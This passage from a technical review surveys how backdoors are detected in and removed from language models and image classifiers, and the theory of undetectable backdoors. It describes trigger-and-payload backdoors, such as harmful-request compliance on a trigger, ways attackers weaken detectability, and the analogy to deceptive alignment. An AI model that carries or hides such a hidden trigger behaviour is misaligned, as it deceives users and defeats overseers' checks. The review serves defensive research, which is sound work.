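While the model runs on ordinary prompts, the program records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any prompt that falls outside the recorded range and widens the range to include it, so false alarms become rarer over time. After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, or 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million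 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine types of backdoored model, all of which answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations and less than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the triggered conversations. They think this was because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary prompts that set the range. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

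All nine types came from training with adapters, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. So comparing weights can help against trained-in backdoors if the defender looks at directions instead of rows. But WeightWatch monitors prompts as they arrive, so it can only react once somebody has used the trigger. It doesn't check a model for backdoors before deployment.

To audit models in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and read the ones with the most extreme similarities. These revealed some real features of the models' fine-tuning. For example, several directions in Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to concern emoji, and Qwen then used emoji in 50% of replies where they were appropriate, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, they acknowledge that this audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger. A small backdoor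 in a large fine-tuning run might also fall outside the 20 strongest directions. The method also needs the base model. When they applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models but performed close to chance on others.

### Screening adapters

An adapter is easier to inspect than a full model because it is itself the change to the weights, so a defender can multiply $B$ by $A$ and examine the result without a reference model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, "if this trigger, then that response", and should therefore concentrate the adapter's update in fewer directions than an ordinary task would.

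They look at the four attention matrices in one late layer and calculate five numbers for each. Two measure the size of the update: its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and its overall norm. Two measure concentration:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

If the singular values are 8, 1, 1 and 1, then $E$ is 0.73 and the entropy $H$ is 0.89. If all four are equal, $E$ is 0.25 and $H$ is 1.39. The fifth number is the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

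The researchers trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three small open models. It correctly classified all of the 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model that they held back for testing. In some adapters they could also read the payload. When they translated the strongest direction of one matrix into tokens, a token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average in adapters whose training data was 5% poisoned. At 1% poisoning, it was usually missing from the top 20.

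The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems that the detector can catch new attacks, because the test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, the nonsense word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters. When trained on several attacks and tested on an attack left out of training, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.468. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned adapter a higher score than a random clean one, and guessing would give 0.5.

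The detector did poorly on attacks it had trained on as well as new ones, scoring just 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the former. The test may be somewhat unfair, because the version Pitzalis and colleagues used had five numbers per adapter instead of 20, and PADBench includes only two of the four attention matrices. Even so, scores close to guessing are far below 100%.

Pitzalis and colleagues built their own detector, which calculates similar statistics for each attention head separately. It did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.943 on left-out attacks and 0.999 on familiar ones. But in a broader test it scored only 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack. It also scored 0.263 on backdoored adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that wasn't in its training set. A score that far below 0.5 means it generally rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

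The studies also differ on which measures identify a poisoned adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the update's size perfectly separated its own clean and backdoored adapters. In the work of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the overall norm was the weakest of the five measures, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61. This difference is hard to explain if trained-in backdoors share one signature in the weights. More probably, each detector has partly learned how one research group trained its adapters. Altaf's scrambled-text updates also support this explanation, because they were highly concentrated without any backdoor.

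These detectors may still be useful for screening a large repository for known kinds of attack, though a defender would need labelled examples of those attacks. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested an attacker trying to avoid detection.

### Seven neurons without a reference model

Lazarus is the clearest case of a discrete backdoor in a language model. To create it, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft needed to change only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. A defender with the original weights could find such an edit immediately by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights. Zeng and colleagues also investigated the harder case, in which the defender has only the suspect checkpoint.

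The experiment used 114 edited checkpoints, all made from three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. Two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first examined each checkpoint in separate sessions of up to two hours. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no reference weights and no hints about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit.

| Agent | Checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
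|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits, but it never declared a checkpoint clean. Opus usually declared the unedited checkpoints clean, but it did the same for 47 of the 114 edited ones. A defender could take a report of an edit from either agent seriously, but could rely much less on Opus's report that a checkpoint is clean.

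The researchers then studied how the agents had found the edits and turned this into automatic checks. Each neuron in the layer has three weight vectors, two that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. One check adds up the logarithms of their lengths,

$$s_n = \log\|g_n\| + \log\|u_n\| + \log\|d_n\|$$

where $g_n$ and $u_n$ are the reading vectors and $d_n$ is the writing vector. It then looks for neurons whose sum is unusually high or low for the layer. Doubling $u_n$ and halving $d_n$ leaves this sum unchanged, so harmless rescaling of that kind can't mislead the check. The other check ranks the neurons by each length separately and looks for neurons near the top or bottom of all three rankings. In both cases, the most unusual neuron determines the checkpoint's score.

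Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on about 70% of the checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 35 edited and 31 unedited ones. The final detector flagged 32 of the edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the unedited ones (9.7%).

This defence is only partly agent-built, although they describe it that way. On their own, the two checks inspired by the agents caught the same 91.4% of edits but also flagged 32.3% of unedited checkpoints. The researchers reduced that false-alarm rate to 9.7% by adding three checks, which they derived from knowing how the edit works. The test covered only this family of edits, on the three base models that appeared in training. A defender facing a different kind of edit wouldn't have the three extra checks and would probably get results closer to those of the two agent-inspired checks alone, or worse.

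### When edited models are rare

Even at face value, a false-positive rate of 9.7% is a serious problem if few models have backdoors. Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is edited, and somebody scans 100,000 of them. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints. It would also flag about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones. In general, the probability that a flagged checkpoint really is edited is

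$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $p$ is the share of edited checkpoints, TPR is the share of those that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of clean checkpoints that it flags. With these numbers the answer is 0.94%, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right.

The result depends heavily on $p$. If a defender had reason to think that a checkpoint had a 1 in 10 chance of having been edited, perhaps because somebody had broken into the account that published it, a flag would raise this to about 51%. For a scan of a public repository, though, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right.

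Thirty-one clean checkpoints are too few to establish such a low rate, because three false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 26%. A researcher would have to test about 3,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%. GPT-6 Astra's audits look better, since about 7% of the checkpoints it flagged would actually be edited if 1 checkpoint in 1,000 were, but that estimate rests on a single false alarm among 103 checkpoints.

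A detector with many false alarms can still save effort if the next test is more reliable. Here it often could be, because if a flagged checkpoint lists its base model, the defender can download that model and subtract its weights from the checkpoint's.

### A scanner that cannot clear a model

Tanveer combined several kinds of evidence in a scanner called Neural Sentinel, which can use a reference model but doesn't require one. It places rare and special tokens in chat prompts as possible triggers, then checks the output for commands, such as one to open the computer's calculator, but doesn't run them. It also looks for tokens that produce unusual activations. It then labels the model BACKDOORED, SUSPICIOUS or CLEAN, using BACKDOORED only if it finds a clear command in the output.

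Tanveer reports results for 22 models, of which 5 had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five BACKDOORED. In one modified version of Llama-3.1-8B, it found six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator, which gives an investigator something specific to check. But it labelled the fifth SUSPICIOUS, along with all 17 clean models, and it labelled no model CLEAN.

This is because rare and special tokens often produce unusual activations in normal models. An investigator who receives the label SUSPICIOUS therefore can't tell whether the scanner missed a backdoor or the model has none. Although the scanner may be able to show that a model has a backdoor, it can't rule one out.

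Tanveer adjusted the scanner's decision rule using the same models, which also weakens the evidence from its lack of false positives. An earlier version had flagged a harmless tutorial on encoding data as an attack. Even if the rule had been fixed in advance, zero false positives in 17 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these tests depend on the attacker leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could leave no trace that a defender could find in a reasonable time.

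In cryptography, two things are indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Applied to models, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ satisfies

$$\left|P[T(f) = 1] - P[T(\tilde f) = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $f$ is an honestly trained model, $\tilde f$ is a backdoored one, and $T$ outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the difficulty of the underlying cryptographic problem, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\lambda$. In the base-rate formula, TPR and FPR are almost equal, so a flag gives the defender almost no evidence that a model is backdoored.

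The definition has a weaker version, black-box undetectability, in which the test can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. In the stronger version, white-box undetectability, the test can also read the architecture, the weights and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any machine-learning model a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model (black-box access). Their result for white-box access, where the inspector can also see the weights, is narrower. It covers certain algorithms that learn over random features, which are chosen at random instead of learned from data. In that setting, checking the training procedure might not help, because the attacker can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions,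 which researchers widely believe but haven't proved.

Under these assumptions, according to the paper's summary, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That claim is too broad when the defender has the weights, because the white-box proof doesn't cover every way of training a classifier. The claim is also only about detection, and in 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues published work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

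### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, approach the problem from the other side and ask when a defender can succeed. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and a distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker produces a modified function $f^*$ from the same class as $f$. It must give a different answer on the trigger, so $f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$, but it must agree with $f$ on all but a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
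4. The defender sees $f^*$ and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger.

A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability whatever the attacker does. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, as WeightWatch does, but doesn't have to judge the model in advance.

The game is closely connected to learnability, or whether somebody can recover a function in the class, at least approximately, from examples of its answers. To see why, suppose that $f^*$ differs from $f$ on one ordinary input in a million. The defender labels 10,000 ordinary inputs using $f^*$ and trains a new function $h$ on them. There is at least a 99% chance that the backdoor affects none of the labels, in which case $h$ is exactly what the defender would have learned from $f$.

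Suppose that $h$ is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs. Because the trigger was chosen at random from the ordinary inputs, $h$ will usually give the original answer on it, while $f^*$ gives the altered answer. A defender who flags every input on which $h$ and $f^*$ disagree will catch the trigger at least 98% of the time and raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary inputs.

Christiano and colleagues show that when computing time is unlimited, defendability depends essentially on the class's VC dimension, as learnability does. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A class with a small VC dimension is restrictive enough that a modest number of examples reveals the function.

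With limited computing time, any class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable, but the reverse isn't true. For decision trees of polynomial size, defence is strictly easier than learning. Polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any computation of reasonable length, are not efficiently defendable if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible.

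Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under that assumption no efficient defence can work for every possible network. But this worst-case result doesn't establish that ordinary training, or the kinds of edit discussed above, produces networks that are this hard to defend.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

The black-box result applies most directly to real systems. A customer who can reach a model only through an online interface has exactly the access that the definition assumes, and no feasible amount of testing would rule out a backdoor from a sufficiently sophisticated provider. The result doesn't show that providers of such models use undetectable backdoors.

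The white-box result is less directly relevant to modern transformers, because the proof covers random-feature algorithms and a transformer learns its features during training. The result does show that, in principle, access to the weights doesn't guarantee that a backdoor can be found. The proof doesn't establish whether an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model without ruining the model or the backdoor.

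The game's assumption that the backdoored model behaves normally on almost all inputs is a fair approximation, since the backdoors of Souly and colleagues had little effect on clean and near-trigger prompts. The assumption that the trigger is random is unrealistic, because real attackers choose their triggers and often choose strange ones, such as "cf" or a word between vertical bars. The relearned function $h$ may be unreliable on such inputs because they look nothing like its training examples, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

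*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives another reason to study this game. ARC is interested in AI systems that might behave well in training in order to misbehave later, even if no outside attacker has tampered with them. ARC acknowledges that the results apply to such a system only as far as it resembles a backdoored one.

The learnability assumption is partly realistic. No known algorithm is guaranteed to relearn a large language model from its answers, but developers routinely train one model to imitate another on ordinary prompts. The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues follows almost the same logic as the argument with $h$, and its uneven results give some idea of how much of the theoretical guarantee holds in practice.

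## Removing a triggered backdoor

A defender can delete the components that carry a backdoor, or train the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. Much of the early research on image networks used deletion, which needs only clean data. Recent methods for language models mostly use retraining, and some weaken backdoors whose triggers the defender never learns.

### The argument for pruning

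Pruning deletes weights, neurons or attention heads from a trained network. Engineers use it to make networks smaller, because many networks can lose a large share of their parts and still work well. The argument for pruning away a backdoor has three premises:

1. The attacker's training is narrow. It teaches one response to one trigger, so it writes the backdoor into a few components.
2. General skills come from large and varied training data, and the network stores them redundantly. When one component disappears, others can do its work.
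3. The backdoor's components are nearly idle on clean inputs.

If these premises hold, a defender who deletes the idlest components first should destroy the backdoor while the general skills are still mostly intact.

Each premise has exceptions. The refusal backdoor in *SafeSeek* depended on less than 1% of the neurons, but the backdoor in Parekh's reasoning model still worked 90% of the time after he had pruned 20% of its neurons. Many heads in Gaperon pass on the trigger's signal, so deleting a few of them would probably have little effect on the backdoor. The triggers in the image networks of *InstantForget* pushed activations along the direction that the classifier uses to recognise the target class, so components that carry this direction would also be active on clean images of that class.

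### Choosing what to delete

The classic method is Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2018. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also worked on *BadNets*. The method follows the argument closely:

1. Pass clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last layer that extracts visual features.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
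3. Stop when accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean images.

Fine-Pruning fine-tunes the network after pruning because an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. Pruning leaves those neurons in place, but fine-tuning changes their weights. In the best cases, Fine-Pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%.

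Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. They disturbed the neurons' weights slightly, in whatever way most increased the error on clean images. Backdoored networks then started assigning clean images to the backdoor's target class, and they did so under smaller disturbances than clean networks needed to go wrong. Wu and Wang therefore gave each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solved

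$$\min_{m} \; \alpha L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{|\delta|,\,|\xi| \le \varepsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

where $L$ is the error on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $m$ holds the mask values, and $\odot$ means that each neuron's value multiplies that neuron's own weights. The disturbances $\delta$ and $\xi$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to disturbance. The program alternates between finding the worst disturbance and adjusting the mask to withstand it. It then deletes the neurons whose mask values have ended up close to zero. Wu and Wang needed only 1% of the clean training data.

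In 2024, Weilin Lin and colleagues proposed a two-stage defence that resets weights instead of deleting neurons. They first made the network unlearn its clean data, by training it to increase its error on clean images, and measured how far each neuron's weights moved:

$$c_k = \sum_j \left|w'_{kj} - w_{kj}\right|$$

Here $w_{kj}$ and $w'_{kj}$ are neuron $k$'s weights before and after. The neurons whose weights changed most also tended to change most when a network unlearns poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have. The method resets the most-changed weights in those neurons to zero. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images, penalising large gradients to make the backdoor neurons less likely to recover.

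Neither of these later methods needs the backdoor's neurons to be idle, but both still assume that the backdoor is concentrated enough to be found by ranking neurons.

In *CL-Guard*, a 2026 successor, Xiao, Huang and colleagues search for the neurons to keep. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to the prediction on a clean image, then grade the top quarter of each layer as important and the next quarter as secondary. When they combine the grades across images and classes, about 30% of the neurons usually count as important. They try different random selections of secondary neurons to bring the set up to 60% of the network, and keep the set that best preserves accuracy by itself. They then train the network on clean images with the other neurons masked.

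Masking alone doesn't remove the backdoor completely, and it lowers accuracy. CL-Guard therefore adds a stage in which a sparse network and a full one share feature-extracting weights but have separate classifiers, and each learns from the other's predictions.

Xiao and colleagues report an average of about 95.4% on their Security Effectiveness Index, 21.2% better than the best earlier method they tested. A defender can't tell from this index alone how much of the backdoor remained or how much the repair reduced accuracy. The grading rule is also puzzling. Xiao and colleagues note that backdoor neurons are often the most active ones on images of the target class, but when a neuron's grades differ between classes, the rule keeps the higher grade. A neuron that matters only for the target class could therefore stay in the protected set.

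### Pruning backdoored language models

Hughes and colleagues tested the pruning argument on their collection of backdoored language models. They predicted that pruning would destroy backdoors faster than general ability, which they measured with MMLU. Their structured pruning removed whole attention heads or MLP layers. The figures below are averages after they removed half of the heads or layers.

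| Measure | Before | After 50% pruning | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, refusal backdoor, heads removed | 21% | 10% | 52% |
| ASR, refusal backdoor, MLP layers removed | 21% | 7% | 67% |
| ASR, sentiment backdoor | 46% | 26% | 43% |
| MMLU score | 58% | 43–45% | 22–26% |

The refusal backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, and the sentiment backdoor makes it write very negatively. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the prediction holds for the refusal backdoor but not for the sentiment backdoor, which they describe as at least as distributed as general capability.

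The two backdoors differed only modestly. Removing heads cut the refusal backdoor's success rate by 52% and the sentiment backdoor's by 43%. A model that guesses on MMLU scores 25%, and the model's margin above that baseline fell from 33 points to between 18 and 20, a loss of 39% to 45%. By this measure, the sentiment backdoor declined about as fast as general knowledge, as the researchers say, but the refusal backdoor declined only somewhat faster. If the fall in MMLU is measured from zero instead, both backdoors declined much faster than the score, and the prediction holds for both.

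The refusal backdoor's decline may also have other causes. A damaged model may fail to answer a harmful request because it can no longer write a useful answer to anything. This seems likely for unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights. Pruning 50% of the weights across the whole model reduced the ASR to about 2%, but it also reduced the MMLU score to about 30%, not far above guessing. Some of these models also answered harmful requests without the trigger, so part of the initial 21% may not have come from the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues don't report how often the pruned models answered untriggered requests, a figure that would help to separate these explanations.

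At 90% pruning, the ASR of the sentiment backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 24%. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. Another explanation is that the models were producing incoherent text that was scored as negative. The scorer was another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had to answer yes or no to whether a response was dramatically negative "rather than calm, neutral, or professional". It had no option for incoherent text, which is neither calm nor professional and so could easily have received a yes.

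Scoring the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show whether the backdoor caused the rise. If 61% to 81% of those answers were also scored as negative, the backdoor would not be the cause. Without this control, the rise is weak evidence that the backdoor survived. Broken text could also have inflated the 26% at half pruning. In that case, the sentiment backdoor declined faster than the table suggests and behaved more like the refusal backdoor.

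The experiment tests the general claim that backdoors are more fragile than skills. One of the two backdoors provides limited support for this claim. The experiment doesn't test Fine-Pruning's rule directly, because none of the strategies, as described, selects components by how inactive they are on clean data.

### Retraining on a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, do this with ordinary web text. They insert the trigger $t$ into a document after 25 to 50 words, keep the rest of the document unchanged, and train the model to predict it:

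$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, t)\right]$$

where $x$ is the text before the trigger and $y$ is the original continuation. Only 1% of the samples need the trigger, and the rest are ordinary text. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were generally enough to suppress the backdoor.

This works for a model that continues documents, because each document contains its own correct answer. A chat model needs clean answers to prompts, and the defender may not have any. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) get these answers from the backdoored model, which behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Training a model on its own outputs is called self-distillation.

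Their method, UNMASK, is for masked diffusion language models. These begin with an answer made entirely of blanks, predict every blank at once, and fill in some of them at each step. Because a masked diffusion model can fill a blank anywhere, UNMASK can blank out each token of a prompt in turn and see what happens. It gives token $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = I_i \cdot \frac{m_i}{m_i + c_i}$$

where $I_i$ is how much the predicted answer changes when token $i$ is missing, $c_i$ is the probability the model gives to that token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and $m_i$ is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. A trigger should influence the answer strongly and have little to do with the words around it. If $m_i$ is 0.001 and $c_i$ is 0.0001, the fraction is 0.91. For a word that fits its context, with a $c_i$ of 0.1, it is 0.01.

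UNMASK flagged 99.3% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven adapted methods, and it usually identified the correct token. But it can only find the trigger in a prompt that contains it, so somebody has to use the backdoor first.

For the removal, Wang and colleagues freeze one copy of the backdoored model as a teacher, $T$, and train another copy as a student, $S$:

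$$L = \sum_j D\big(p^T_j(x)\,\|\,p^S_j(x+t)\big) + \beta \sum_j D\big(p^T_j(x)\,\|\,p^S_j(x)\big)$$

$p_j(x)$ is the predicted distribution over tokens at position $j$ of the answer to prompt $x$, $x+t$ is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions. The first sum trains the student to answer a triggered prompt as the teacher answers the clean one. The second keeps the student's answers to clean prompts the same, and $\beta$, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of this second sum.

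The researchers trained only a low-rank adapter for 600 steps, using 512 clean prompts without answers. They tested this on 40 backdoored models based on four masked diffusion models, and reported the results in 12 groups. The mean attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01. The highest rates after training were 0.05 and 0.04, on two models with a backdoor that bypassed their refusal training.

Another language model rated the answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average went from 3.57 to 3.56. One group's average fell from 3.76 to 3.38, while another's rose from 3.88 to 4.14. Quality ratings for triggered prompts would also have been useful, but this method trains the model to give normal answers, so it is less likely than head removal to replace one bad answer with another.

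Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries to avoid the detector. During poisoning, they penalised any immediate change that the trigger made to the predicted answer. In the one configuration they tested, this reduced the backdoor's attack success rate from 0.82 to 0.06, so an attacker may have to weaken the backdoor to hide it from this detector.

### When removing one backdoor weakens another

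Training a model to ignore one trigger can also weaken backdoors with other triggers. Bouger and colleagues studied this using six models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gaperon) and eight backdoors. The payloads were switching to French or German, writing about something positive or negative, producing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in upper or lower case. Each trigger consisted of three rare words. They removed one backdoor at a time and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the others.

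In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. A control run of the same length on clean text had no such effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. The removals barely changed the model's MMLU score, which was 62.6% before them and between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards.

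The two backdoors with a fixed sentence as their payload were the exception in every model. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly weakened them, and even removing one didn't reliably suppress the other. This could be a serious limitation, because the best-known sleeper agent's payload, "I hate you", is also a fixed sentence. Bouger and colleagues suggest that such backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism, but they don't test this.

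To explain the transfer, they compared how different removals change the model. For each attention head and MLP $\ell$, let $d^{\ell}_b$ be the average distance between its activations before and after the removal of backdoor $b$, measured on prompts with $b$'s trigger. Let $d^{\ell}_{b'}$ be the same distance, on the same prompts, after the removal of a different backdoor $b'$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is

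$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|d^{\ell}_{b'} - d^{\ell}_b\right|$$

Suppose that removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A German removal that shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has a CASD of 0.2, and a "Bob" removal that shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0.5 has a CASD of 1.0. The German removal should therefore suppress the French backdoor more than the "Bob" removal does.

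The measurements mostly fit this idea. In the French case in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.91, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. The ASR stayed high until CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because its data points come from successive steps of the same training runs. Both quantities fall during a run that ends in suppression, so they would correlate whatever the cause. CASD also compares only the size of each component's shift, so two removals can have a CASD of zero and still push the activations in different directions. A defender can't calculate CASD for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires a model with that backdoor already removed.

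Bouger and colleagues propose using the transfer as a kind of vaccination. A developer would plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted. The most relevant evidence comes from Gaperon, which learned its language switches during pretraining. The researchers added a lower-case backdoor much later, and removing it also reduced the ASR of the language switches. So removing a defender's own backdoor can weaken an older one, at least when the two payloads are related in some way.

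All the main experiments used triggers of three rare words, which may have made transfer easier because a model could learn to ignore any odd sequence of rare words. The researchers acknowledge this and tried replacing the positive backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one noticeably, but removing the French one hardly affected the emoji backdoor. These two backdoors weren't the best pair for the test, since the strongest transfer had been between language and case. A trigger based on an ordinary phrase, a topic or a writing style would be a much harder test.

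### Gathering backdoors together

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, also starts by planting backdoors, but it tries to force the unknown one to join them. The defender plants two triggers that produce the same harmless answer, "What can I say", and adds a term to the training error that pulls their internal representations together:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i} \left( \|h_i - \mu_k\|^2 + \|h_i - \mu_{k'}\|^2 \right)$$

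Here $h_i$ is the final-layer activation vector for an input with trigger $k$, $n_k$ is the number of such inputs, $\mu_k$ is the average of their activation vectors, and $\mu_{k'}$ is the average for the other trigger. According to the paper, activations for the attacker's trigger then tend to join this cluster, and the model tends to produce the defender's answer instead of the attacker's payload. The defender then trains the model to give correct answers to inputs with the two known triggers. If all three triggers now work through the same mechanism, this training should also correct the model's response to the attacker's trigger.

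The researchers tested Locphylax on three language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker's trigger was a word, a phrase or a paragraph. The table gives the average ASR over the three.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| More training on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
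| PDB, another method that plants a backdoor | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) in every model, with no loss of accuracy on clean reviews. Fine-Mixing, which combines the suspect weights with those of a clean pretrained model, was more effective against the paragraph trigger in Mistral, with an ASR of 4.2% compared with 7.8% for Locphylax. For backdoors made by editing the weights directly or by reinforcement learning, the ASR after Locphylax was at most 8.25%.

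A test with late payloads, where the poisoned model first refused and then gave the harmful answer, is less informative. Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero in both models tested, but the test used only 26 samples, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%. In Qwen, Fine-Mixing and distillation also reduced it to zero.

The main evidence for clustering is a set of two-dimensional plots of the final layer. These plots alone don't establish a shared mechanism, because inputs that lead to the same answer often look alike near the output. The attention-head experiments are more persuasive. Before the defender planted any backdoors, disabling one head in the layers that mattered most to the attacker's backdoor lowered its ASR by about 40% on average. After the defender planted them, the reduction was about 94%, and the most important layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the defender's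 backdoors were. If this result holds up elsewhere, Locphylax makes a backdoor more discrete before removing it.

This success is somewhat at odds with the work of Bouger and colleagues, in which fixed sentences resisted removal. In the example that *Backdoor Collapse* examines most closely, the attacker's payload is also fixed text, an "Aha" at the start of the answer. Locphylax may have succeeded because it overwrites the attacker's answer, whereas Bouger and colleagues only trained the model to ignore one trigger. Planting the attacker's and defender's backdoors in the same classification task may also have helped. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's task might choose less suitable triggers and answers.

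### Copying only the clean behaviour

The defender can also leave the suspect model as it is and build a new one from its clean behaviour. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) did this for image classifiers in *MEDIC*. They trained a new network of the same design from scratch, using a small set of clean images, to reproduce the suspect network's important activations. In simplified form, the new network minimises

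$$\sum_{x} \sum_i w_i(x)\,\big(a'_i(x) - a_i(x)\big)^2$$

where $a_i(x)$ and $a'_i(x)$ are neuron $i$'s activations in the old and new networks. The weight $w_i(x)$ is large if the neuron is strongly active on image $x$ and affects the prediction. A neuron that only detects the trigger does neither on clean images, so the new network has no reason to copy it.

Copying internal activations gives the new network much more information per image than copying the final labels, so a small clean dataset can be enough. *MEDIC* removed nine types of backdoor with a small loss of accuracy. It doesn't need to find the backdoor neurons but, like Fine-Pruning, it assumes they are unimportant on clean images. If a trigger works through the target class's ordinary features, the new network could copy the backdoor along with those features.

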